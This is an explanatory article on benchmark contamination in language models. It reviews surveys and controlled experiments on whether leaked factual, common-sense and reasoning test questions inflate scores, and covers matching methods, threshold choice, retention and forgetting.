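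A leaked copy may leave out the test question's wrong options or word the question differently. The model then has to do more than repeat memorized text, and a fact it has seen in only one form may not help much.

### Carry-over between questions

Leaks could raise overall scores less on factual benchmarks if leaked questions don't help a model answer the others, but this cannot explain a small accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions. When leaked questions do help with the others, accuracy rises on the clean questions too, so comparing the two subsets subtracts that benefit.

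Suppose a model would score 70% on a common-sense benchmark without any leaks. Half of the questions leak, and the patterns they share lift its accuracy on every question to 74%. If r is 0.2, accuracy on the leaked questions rises another 5.2 points (0.2 × 26) to 79.2%. That 5.2-point gap between leaked and clean questions understates the inflation, because the overall score is 76.6%, which is 6.6 points too high. Without carry-over, accuracy would stay at 70% on the clean questions and reach 76% on the leaked ones, so the gap would be 6 points and the overall score would be 3 points too high.

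In this example, carry-over therefore more than doubles the inflation but slightly narrows the gap. If common-sense items share patterns and facts do not, that difference alone would tend to give MMLU a larger gap than HellaSwag, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for Llama-2 70B. The estimated performance gain doesn't capture carry-over either, because it also uses the clean subset as its baseline. To detect carry-over, researchers need to compare the model with a copy that never saw the leaked questions.

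Training on some factual questions can also help a model answer others. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, alongside one biography of each person. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%, compared with 9.7% when the questions came only after the biographies. The questions improved the model's ability to retrieve facts about other people, but it still had to learn those facts from their biographies. The training data had four question-and-answer entries for every biography, whereas leaked trivia makes up a minute share of real training data.

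Common-sense items may have less in common than the explanation assumes. When *Memory Dial* (2026) used a training method that strengthens memorisation, accuracy on the Turkish version of XCOPA, a common-sense benchmark, rose by 7.6 points on items the model had seen but only 0.8 points on items it had not.

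## Why might factual questions gain more from leaks?

Factual questions might gain more from leaks because a model can't work out their answers. If it hasn't stored the year a library opened, for example, it has to guess. A leaked question supplies the missing fact, and the model can repeat a one-word answer without understanding anything. The solution to a mathematics problem is longer, so the model has more chances to make a mistake when reproducing it, and a memorised solution is no use if the test changes the numbers.

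If this is right, retention should be higher for facts. A leak should also matter less for many reasoning questions, since a model that can do simple arithmetic solves the problem about Beth's cookies even if the problem never leaked.

The argument is weaker when the test repeats a leaked problem word for word. The model then only has to remember that the answer to the cookie problem is 6, which is as short as any fact. If a competition problem is too hard for the model, a leak helps in the same way as it does with an obscure fact, because the model would fail without it and the answer is easy to store. So the argument mainly applies when the test changes the problem or the model has to write out the solution.

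Some evidence supports both conditions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with up to 344 million parameters, on text that included copies of the MATH test. Scores rose steeply at around 100 copies but fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Choosing words more randomly also reduced accuracy more on long solutions. With 316 copies, it cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. But when a heavily contaminated model always chose the most probable word, length made almost no difference.

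### Trivia questions that repeat

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that repeated questions can greatly raise factual scores. They studied TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which each have a training set for fine-tuning and a separate test set. No question appears word for word in both sets, but many test questions are rewordings of training questions. For example, the TriviaQA test question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" is a rewording of a training question.

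To find such semantic duplicates, annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a duplicate. Of 100 duplicate pairs the researchers examined, 81 differed by only a word or two.

They then compared scores on three groups of test questions: those with a duplicate in the training set, those whose answer appeared there only for a different question, and those for which neither the question nor the answer appeared there. The table shows the percentage correct on TriviaQA for three of the systems.

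| System | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, a language model answering from memory | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads Wikipedia passages first | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| Lookup program | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

The lookup program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It scored 28.9% on the benchmark as a whole, compared with 26.7% for BART. This shows that a program can answer repeated factual questions without understanding them.

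Lewis and colleagues put the average difference between the first and last groups at 63 points, though the scores they list give an average nearer 60. The middle group is a fairer baseline than the last, because answers that never appear in training are likely to be more obscure. Against that baseline, BART gained 51 points from repetition. If the two groups were equally hard, its retention was about 0.61, compared with the 0.09 that the web-search study implies for Llama-2 70B on MMLU.

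The repeated questions were probably easier than the new ones, since people tend to ask repeatedly about well-known things. Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look answers up, still did 21 points better on the repeated questions. Some of that gap must also come from memory, because the model trained on the same questions. But even if all 21 points came from easier questions, and BART benefited just as much, about 30 points of BART's gap would remain.

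This result rules out the idea that factual questions are inherently resistant to leaks. It is much weaker evidence about leaks in pretraining, because BART was fine-tuned on the repeated questions, with no unrelated text to dilute them. Many of those questions also had several duplicates, averaging 2.8 each in Natural Questions. The study included no common-sense or reasoning benchmark, so it doesn't show whether repetition would have helped just as much on those.

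### Links between answers and ordinary text

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared factual questions with reasoning questions by tracing answers back to the pretraining text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public. They paired short phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer, and counted how often both appeared in the same document. They divided this count by the number of times the question phrase appeared to get a rough measure of how strongly the text linked the two. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers with stronger links (1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated).

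With three-word phrases, the correlation was above 0.35 for TriviaQA. The researchers divided MMLU's subjects into those that mostly need knowledge and those that mostly need reasoning. The correlation was above 0.25 for the knowledge group and weaker for the reasoning group, but the two groups were similar with five-word phrases. GSM8K and a translation test showed no significant correlation. In larger models, the correlation was stronger on TriviaQA but weaker on MMLU, possibly because MMLU's facts are rarer.

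The researchers also rewrote the prompt's instructions in two versions, one more similar to the training text than the other. Pythia 6.9B answered 17% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the more similar version and 9% with the less similar one. On GSM8K, it scored 2.6% and 2.8%, respectively.

Those low GSM8K scores weaken the comparison. A model that fails 97% of the problems is hardly reasoning, so there is little reasoning to trace. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), which cites this contrast between knowledge and reasoning, also warns that near-chance accuracy limits attribution.

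Wang and colleagues checked that the training text shared no long run of words with the test questions, so the correlations presumably come from ordinary sources of the facts rather than from leaks. The TriviaQA result therefore fits the redundancy explanation, in which ordinary text has already taught the model the fact, at least as well as it fits the idea that factual questions gain more from leaks.

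### Which documents matter for an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had been missing from training. For each of two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions were simple, covering two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

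Each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained the answer to a step but ranked below the top 500.

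The method was what mattered for the mathematical questions. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula.

These results don't establish that a leaked copy matters a lot for a fact and very little for a calculation. Ruis and colleagues deliberately chose types of calculation that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so a leak could have added at most about 20 points on average. Half of the factual questions were ones the model got wrong, which left far more room for a leak to help. A leaked copy might matter as much for a difficult AIME problem as for any fact. The researchers don't claim that contamination is harmless for reasoning, and they say that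 models can overfit to leaked data that appears often enough. They also examined only a sample of the training data, 5 million documents, so they could have missed important pages.

One of their results even supports the view that facts are hard to retain. They expected influence to be concentrated in fewer documents for factual questions than for mathematical ones, but in the larger model it was slightly more concentrated for the mathematical questions. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact several times to memorise it. The evidence for this is weak, since the answers to the 22 factual questions turned up only 30 times in the smaller model's rankings, an average of about 1.4 times per question.

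A document can help a model answer a factual question without stating the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model. One extra training step on a sentence that stated a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points. A step on a sentence that their method ranked as most influential raised it by an average of 0.90 points, although many of these sentences did not state the fact. When they searched the full training data for documents that had helped the model name the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The name alone may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. In larger models, the influential documents were more likely to state the fact.

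### Facts and reasoning inside the model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on a simple division between memorised facts and general reasoning. The researchers removed the parts of OLMo-2 7B's weights that seem to matter for only a few training examples each. The edited model could recite only 3–16% of the passages it had memorised. It kept 74–86% of its original accuracy on factual questions answered from memory, compared with 95–106% on logical reasoning. It also did well on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense benchmark. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for some common types of fact.

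This fits the idea that facts depend on narrow, specific memories and common sense does not, but the model lost even more accuracy on mathematics, keeping only 66–74% of it. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A reasoning benchmark can evidently depend on narrow parts of a model too. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) also found higher memorisation scores on applied mathematics (0.463) than on a simple capitalisation task (0.38). Neither result concerns leaked questions, and Merullo and colleagues point out that a task may need these specialised parts whether or not the model has memorised the particular examples.

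One study of MMLU seems to contradict the idea that memorisation helps at all. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted a question as memorised if a model could reproduce all its options after seeing only the question. By this test, each of three 7-billion-parameter models had memorised between 909 and 982 questions, and accuracy on these was 47.2% lower on average than on the rest.

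However, a model can remember the options without remembering which one is correct, so the test could pick out input-only contamination. A model may also be able to reproduce options it hasn't memorised. Some MMLU questions, for example, give two statements and offer the four combinations of true and false as options, which a model could easily reproduce after seeing similar examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues argue that the memorised questions were relatively easy, because most of them are missing from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. That evidence is indirect, and the models' poor scores suggest that they found the questions hard.

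### What would count as a refutation

To refute the idea that factual questions gain less from leaks, researchers would need to leak randomly chosen factual and other questions to the same model. Each leaked question would appear with its answer, the same number of times and at similar points in pretraining. If leaking raised accuracy clearly more on factual questions than on the others, measured against similar questions left out of training, the idea would be wrong for that model and number of exposures. The comparison should include common-sense questions, because the supposed difference first appeared on HellaSwag and most work on tracing answers compares facts with mathematics. All questions should use the same answer format.

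Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came close to this design. They inserted randomly chosen questions from PopQA, MMLU and three common-sense benchmarks into pretraining data, 1 to 256 times each, and left others out. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, which tests facts, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. The dispute is therefore about which kind of benchmark gains more from a leak.

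## Do larger surveys of contaminated benchmarks show the same pattern?

Larger surveys do not show a consistent difference between factual and common-sense benchmarks. Singh and colleagues made the broadest comparison of score gains, covering 13 benchmarks and seven models. Their result for MMLU depends on how they matched test questions to training text. Most of the models show no significant gain on MMLU with three of the matching methods, but all seven do with the fourth, and the largest model then gains at least 10 points, about as much as on HellaSwag.

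Four of the models are from Llama 1, Meta's first series, and have 7 to 65 billion parameters. The other three are Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers could search the actual training data of both series.

### Four ways to match text

OpenAI used an early version of this approach in its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It removed every question that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training data and retested the model on the rest. The four methods that Singh and colleagues compared also look for shared runs of text, but they score each question from 0 (no match) to 1 (a complete match). All four worked best with a minimum run of eight tokens.

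- The n-gram method calculates what share of the question's eight-token runs appear anywhere in the training data.
- The token method calculates what share of the question's tokens fall inside at least one matching run.
- The extension method, which Meta used for Llama 2, lengthens each match in both directions and can skip a few mismatched tokens. It then counts tokens in the same way as the token method.
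- The longest-match method, which Singh and colleagues introduced, counts only the tokens in the single longest match.

Suppose two separate eight-token phrases from a 100-token question appear on unrelated web pages. The token method gives the question a score of 0.16, and the longest-match method gives it 0.08. If one page contains a continuous 16-token passage from the question instead, both methods give 0.16. The n-gram method also gives a higher score for the continuous passage, about 0.10 compared with 0.02 for the scattered phrases.

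Meta warned in *Llama 2* that a question with scattered matches may never have appeared whole in the training data. Such matches are common in mathematics problems, which reuse stock phrases. Counting only the longest match reduces the risk of wrongly labeling these questions as contaminated.

### How the researchers chose a threshold

To split a benchmark into clean and contaminated subsets, researchers have to decide how high a score counts as contamination. Singh and colleagues tried many thresholds for each model and benchmark. At each one, they calculated the estimated performance gain (whole-benchmark accuracy minus clean accuracy) and divided it by a standard error:

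z = estimated performance gain ÷ (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on individual questions, and N is the number of clean questions. They kept the threshold with the highest z. Dividing by the standard error stops them from choosing a threshold that leaves very few clean questions, where a large gain could easily be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues chose low thresholds, such as 0.08 or 0.09 for the Llama models on MMLU with the longest-match method. The shortest match has eight tokens, so one shared phrase is enough to flag almost any question of up to 100 tokens. One GSM8K problem, about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, scored 0.115 because the training data contained a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones did not, and Singh and colleagues thought it was probably a real case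 of contamination. It may be, but a shared phrase is far weaker evidence of a leak than a page that reproduces the whole problem.

### Results across 13 benchmarks

The table covers ten of the benchmarks and shows how many of the seven models had a significant gain on each. The third column gives the range across the n-gram, token and extension methods. The last column gives the estimated performance gain for the largest Llama model, using the best method for each benchmark.

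| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a gain, three older methods | Models with a gain, longest match | Gain for Llama 65B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | specific facts | 5–7 | 7 | under 10 |
| Natural Questions | specific facts | 1–2 | 1 | not significant |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 2–3 | 7 | 10 to 15 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 7 | 7 | 10 to 15 |
| PIQA | common sense | 7 | 7 | 10 to 15 |
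| SIQA | common sense | 0 | 0 | not significant |
| COPA | common sense | 0 | 0 | not significant |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 0 | 4 | under 10 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0 | 3 | under 10 |
| Big-Bench Hard | varied puzzles | 7 | 7 | about 25 |

Dividing the benchmarks into knowledge and common sense does not explain these results, because they also vary within each group. All seven models gained on TriviaQA but at most two did on Natural Questions, though these are the two purest tests of specific facts. Among the common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA show large gains, while SIQA (social situations) and COPA (causes and effects) show none.

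Some of the missing gains may reflect a lack of data. COPA has only 100 questions, and the searches flagged up to about half of them. For a model that gets 85% right, the standard error with 50 clean questions is about 5 points, so even a 9-point gain would miss the usual two-standard-error threshold. SIQA has about 1,900 questions. If half of them are clean, a gain of more than about 3 points should be detectable, so the SIQA result is better evidence that leaks had little effect.

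The Natural Questions result is harder to interpret. The researchers searched for multiple-choice questions with the correct answer appended, but searched for Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions alone, so many of the matches for these two benchmarks could be input-only contamination. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, and a web page can easily repeat part of a query without answering it. A small gain from such matches is weak evidence of how much scores would rise if the answers leaked too.

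Larger Llama models gained more from contamination than smaller ones on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, but less on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger models already did so well on the last three that leaks could raise their scores only a little. If so, TriviaQA fits the redundancy explanation, in which a leak adds little because the model already knows the fact, but HellaSwag and PIQA fit it equally well.

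### Does the MMLU gain come from leaks?

A 10-point gain for the whole of MMLU implies a gap of at least 10 points between clean and contaminated questions, and more if some questions were clean. Li and colleagues found a gap of only 2.75 points for Llama-2 70B, though they counted a question as contaminated only if a web page contained most of the question and its answer. A nearly complete copy should help a model more than a shared phrase, so it is odd that the looser definition gives the larger effect, unless the web search flagged many pages that Meta never used for training.

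Question length could account for part of the difference. The longest-match method divides the length of the match by the length of the question, so short questions pass the threshold easily. A 40-token question with any match scores at least 0.2, while a 300-token legal scenario needs a continuous match of 24 tokens to reach 0.08. If the long questions were harder for these models, the models would score higher on the contaminated subset even if nothing had leaked. The other three methods, which mostly showed no gain on MMLU, add up all the matches in a question. Length should affect them less, because a long question has more chances to contain several matches.

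This is only a possible explanation, and the longest-match method may instead have succeeded because it ignores scattered phrases, as its designers intended. Comparing clean and contaminated questions of similar length from the same subject would help decide between the two. The subject needs to match because some MMLU subjects have leaked more than others. For example, *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, identifies one educational website that published a substantial part of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations.

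### How scoring affects HellaSwag and PIQA

Of the four common-sense benchmarks, only HellaSwag and PIQA showed a gain, and the researchers scored these two differently from SIQA and COPA. For HellaSwag and PIQA, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. For SIQA and COPA, they listed the options in the prompt with letters and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

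Scoring on text can create a gap even if no questions leaked. If the correct ending of a HellaSwag scene contains a phrase common on the web, a model will tend to give that ending a higher probability, whether or not it has seen the scene. The same phrase makes the search more likely to flag the item, so the contaminated subset contains items that were already easy.

Singh and colleagues raise this possibility and offer preliminary evidence for it. On HellaSwag and PIQA, counting matches only in the answer identified the items models did well on better than counting matches anywhere in the item. Another of their results may have the same cause. When they lowered the minimum match from ten tokens to eight, the share of PIQA items with any match doubled from 34% to 68%, and the estimated gain for Llama 65B rose above about 4 points. They concluded that longer minimum matches miss real contamination.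 But if fluent, familiar phrases make an answer more probable, shorter matches would raise the estimated gain even if the longer minimum missed no contamination.

HellaSwag seems especially open to this problem, because models can often choose the right ending without reading the question. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the questions and found that about 68% of predictions stayed the same. The wrong endings are often nonsense, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% on HellaSwag with the questions and 64.6% without them, where guessing would give 25%. On PIQA, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 86.4% with the questions and 77.1% without them. On WinoGrande, whose answers are single words, the model's accuracy fell to chance without the questions.

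Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main reason the predictions stayed the same, partly because many of those predictions were wrong. Their results do not rule out that leaks raised scores, but they show that the wording of the answers alone has a large effect on a HellaSwag score.

HellaSwag's mix of sources creates a further difficulty, since about two-thirds of its public validation questions come from WikiHow and the rest from video captions. *Gaperon* reports that stronger models' accuracy differs by up to 15 points between the two parts. This could be a sign of contamination, because developers often train on WikiHow pages. Chizhov and colleagues also found that the WikiHow questions were easier for every model they tested, and that 93% of them had an implausible wrong ending, compared with 68% of the caption questions. If a search for contamination flags mostly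 WikiHow questions, models will score higher on the flagged subset partly because its questions are easier.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to build better training sets, found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the clean subset as on the full benchmark for most tests, including MMLU, but not for HellaSwag. To check whether leaks caused the HellaSwag gap, the team removed the contaminated HellaSwag examples from the training data and trained the model again. Its score did not fall, so leaks seem to have had little to do with the gap, at least for that model.

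Scoring on the text of the answers weakens the case that common-sense questions gain more from leaks, since most of the evidence for that came from HellaSwag. It cannot explain the gain on MMLU, which Singh and colleagues scored by letter.

### Choosing the threshold with the largest effect

Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the strongest result can exaggerate the gain. If leaks have no effect, a single comparison has about a 2% chance of showing a gain of more than two standard errors. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such gain is about 21%. Singh and colleagues tried many thresholds and then picked the best of four methods. Their comparisons overlapped heavily, so the risk is lower than for the same number of independent tests. Their formula also overstates the standard error because it ignores that the clean questions are part of the whole benchmark.

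The MATH results show how this selection can make similar results look different. Llama 7B had a significant gain at one threshold and Llama 13B had none at any, but Singh and colleagues point out that the two models' gains changed in almost the same way as the threshold moved. They therefore recommend plotting the gain at every threshold, since a steady rise as more questions count as contaminated is more convincing than a single high point.

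Luck cannot explain the largest effects. With the longest-match method, the highest z averaged 7.3 for MMLU and 10.3 for HellaSwag. A more serious concern for those benchmarks is that the procedure favours any threshold that separates easy questions from hard ones, whether or not contamination made them easy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a wide enough search could select methods that only flag easy questions, but they think such methods are unlikely to work across many benchmarks.

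Researchers can set a threshold without looking at the models' scores. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, had two annotators label 180 claims as contaminated or not, and chose the similarity threshold that agreed best with their labels, matching them 82% of the time. The study also drew both subsets from the same sources and period to reduce differences in topic and style. This approach takes more work and still makes errors, but those errors have no built-in tendency to increase the gain.

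Choosing the threshold most favourable to finding a gain makes a result of no gain more convincing. Singh and colleagues looked for that threshold on SIQA and Natural Questions too, and still found no gain for most models.

### Llama 3

Meta applied much the same approach to its Llama 3 models, using the token method with eight-token runs. For each benchmark, it chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across its three model sizes, so these figures are also likely to be high estimates. The table gives the gains from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The last column shows the clean-contaminated gap, calculated by dividing the largest model's gain by the share of questions contaminated.

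| Benchmark | Share contaminated | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B | Gap, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
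| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |

Natural Questions best supports the idea here that factual questions gain less. Meta found matches for about half of its questions, yet they had virtually no effect on the score. However, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande, which Meta classes as common-sense tests, also gained almost nothing. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that Meta puts in the same group, has a gap of 12 points, though this is based on only about 100 contaminated questions. HellaSwag and PIQA again stand out from the other common-sense tests.

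The figures for Big-Bench Hard are too large to be a believable effect of leaks. Llama 3 405B scored 85.9% on the whole benchmark, so a gain of 41 points implies about 45% on the clean questions and 88% on the contaminated ones. Big-Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, from evaluating Boolean expressions to sorting words alphabetically, and many of its questions follow templates. The 5% of questions that are clean may mostly come from a few unusually hard tasks. Breaking them down by task would test this.

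Meta does not estimate the gain for MMLU because the search flagged too many questions to leave a usable clean subset, even at higher thresholds. The missing figure is a limitation of the token method. The same method found a gain on MMLU for only three of the seven models in the earlier survey. Meta suggests that MMLU may need a different method.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly counted leaks or found effects too small to compare between types of benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches the web for questions from 24 benchmarks, checking every 50-character stretch of each question. For question-answering tests, it checks only the question, so it cannot show whether the answer also leaked. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies the estimated performance gain only to MMLU.

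*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison across benchmark types. It tested a model with 654 million parameters before and after removing contaminated questions, which were identified by searching for overlapping text in the pretraining data and questions with the same meaning in the fine-tuning data. People checked the uncertain cases. The estimated gain from contamination was 1.7 points on GSM8K, 0.6 on Big-Bench Hard and 0.3 on C-Eval, and it was slightly negative on two newer versions of MMLU. Leaks therefore seem to have helped slightly more with reasoning than with knowledge. But a GSM8K score can vary by about 2 points either way by chance, and the model scored 2.3 points higher on the clean part of MBPP, a coding test, than on the whole test. A model this small may also be poor at using leaked questions.

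Two other studies found little or no effect. *HRM-Text* (2026) applied Meta's Llama 2 test to models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The only significant gain was on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where the larger model scored 81.1% on clean questions and 82.3% overall. This gain appeared with only one of the two minimum match lengths. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked 12 benchmarks against samples from four training sets. MMLU was one of only three with more than 0.3% of items matching in any sample, but the matches came from shared background passages and did not reveal answers. Removing the matching items changed accuracy by no more than chance would.

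Some developers now remove matching text before training, which makes this kind of survey harder to repeat. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that searches the data for a late stage of training and deletes documents that overlap with its test questions, although the first version missed some benchmarks because of processing errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using a modified version on all of its training data for 18 benchmarks, and warns that the tool cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. In models trained this way, many of the remaining leaks will be semantic duplicates. Those questions would end up in the clean subset, and any help the model got from them would make the estimated gain smaller.

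## What happens when test questions are mixed into pretraining data?

If pretraining data repeats each leaked question often enough, a small model's accuracy on those questions can rise by more than 50 percentage points. A few copies raise accuracy much less, and the gain can almost disappear if training continues on new text. These findings come from experiments in which researchers chose which questions to leak, how often and when.

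Controlling which questions leak makes the experiments a fairer test than the surveys. If researchers choose the leaked questions at random, those questions are on average as hard as the ones held back, so researchers can directly compare a model's accuracy on the two sets. Training a second model without the leaked questions takes more compute, but it also shows how the leak affects accuracy on questions that did not leak.

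### Up to 144 copies of each question

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web text. They pooled questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, SIQA, the easier half of ARC, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others, with their correct answers, at random positions in the training text. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 36 (32 in their results table) or 144 times. Every group of questions had the same mix of benchmarks, 22% of it from MMLU.

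The researchers first removed near-duplicates, because a leaked question could otherwise reveal the answer to a held-out one. Their deliberately aggressive filter discarded 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1,416 of HellaSwag's 10,042.

They measured the length of training in multiples of "Chinchilla", named after a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The research behind that model suggested that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. One Chinchilla is therefore about 2.5 billion tokens for a model with 124 million parameters and 32 billion for one with 1.6 billion. Developers now usually train for much longer. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 10 Chinchillas.

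The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after one Chinchilla of training.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

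These figures give a better estimate of retention than the surveys do, because the leaked and held-back questions should be equally hard. With four copies, retention was about 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.32 for the largest. With 144 copies, it was at least 0.90 for both.

The larger models in the table also trained on more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, size mattered even more: four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's accuracy and 20 to the largest's. Longer training eventually reduced the gain. For the smallest model, twelve copies added 14.7 points after one Chinchilla and 18 after two, but made no detectable difference after 15 Chinchillas.

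The effect of a single copy was hard to measure because in preliminary runs it often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error. The researchers extrapolated from the effect of four copies and estimated that one copy could add as much as 3 points for the model with 774 million parameters. One copy of each of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of that model's training text.

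### What the pooled scores imply for MMLU

Bordt and colleagues reported only pooled accuracy for these models, but a minimum accuracy on MMLU can be calculated from the results with 144 copies. The smallest model got 3.55% of those questions wrong. Even if every error was on an MMLU question, it missed only about 16% of the leaked MMLU questions (3.55% divided by MMLU's 21.82% share of the questions) and answered at least 84% correctly. The same calculation for the largest model gives at least 79%.

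Models this small usually do little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing. In a later replication, for example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 27.8% when trained without the leaked questions. The leak must therefore have added roughly 50 points or more on MMLU. When the training data repeats the questions this many times, factual questions are no more resistant to leaks than other questions.

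The calculation is uninformative when there are fewer copies of the test questions. With 12 copies, the largest model got 17.7% of the pooled questions wrong, and most of the questions it missed could have been from MMLU. If leaks do raise scores less on factual questions, the difference must appear mainly when there are few copies.

Small numbers of copies are probably also more realistic. Bordt and colleagues searched a 100-billion-token collection of educational web text for passages that closely matched their benchmark questions. Most of the questions with close matches came from MMLU, BoolQ and ARC, and the matching text usually appeared fewer than ten times. Some of the MMLU questions they held back may therefore have leaked anyway, which would make the measured effect of the deliberate leak slightly too small.

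### How the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model and inserted test questions only between the first and second Chinchilla of training. After one more Chinchilla of clean text, the model still did better on the inserted questions, however many copies had been inserted. After five more, it had no detectable advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times.

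When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens of clean text instead of using new text, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. In models trained on leaked questions throughout the run, the gain was largest for questions spread evenly across it, larger even than for those concentrated near the end. A question that crawlers collect repeatedly could therefore have more influence than one with the same number of copies in one place.

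Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. This also shrinks the change the model made when it saw a leaked question. If λ is the weight decay setting and γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, then after T steps

share of the original change remaining = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ).

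If λ is 0.1 and the learning rate stays at 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of the change, and about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the small model, the effect of the leak faded faster than this formula predicts. It also faded without weight decay, but more slowly, and questions with 144 copies still had a detectable advantage after five Chinchillas of clean text.

Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to larger models and estimated that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume the weight decay setting for Llama, and they could not test forgetting directly at that size. An early change to the weights can also influence later changes after its direct contribution has gone. Even if the estimate for Llama 3 is right, the model may still remember questions that leaked during the other 90% of training.

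### Results for individual benchmarks

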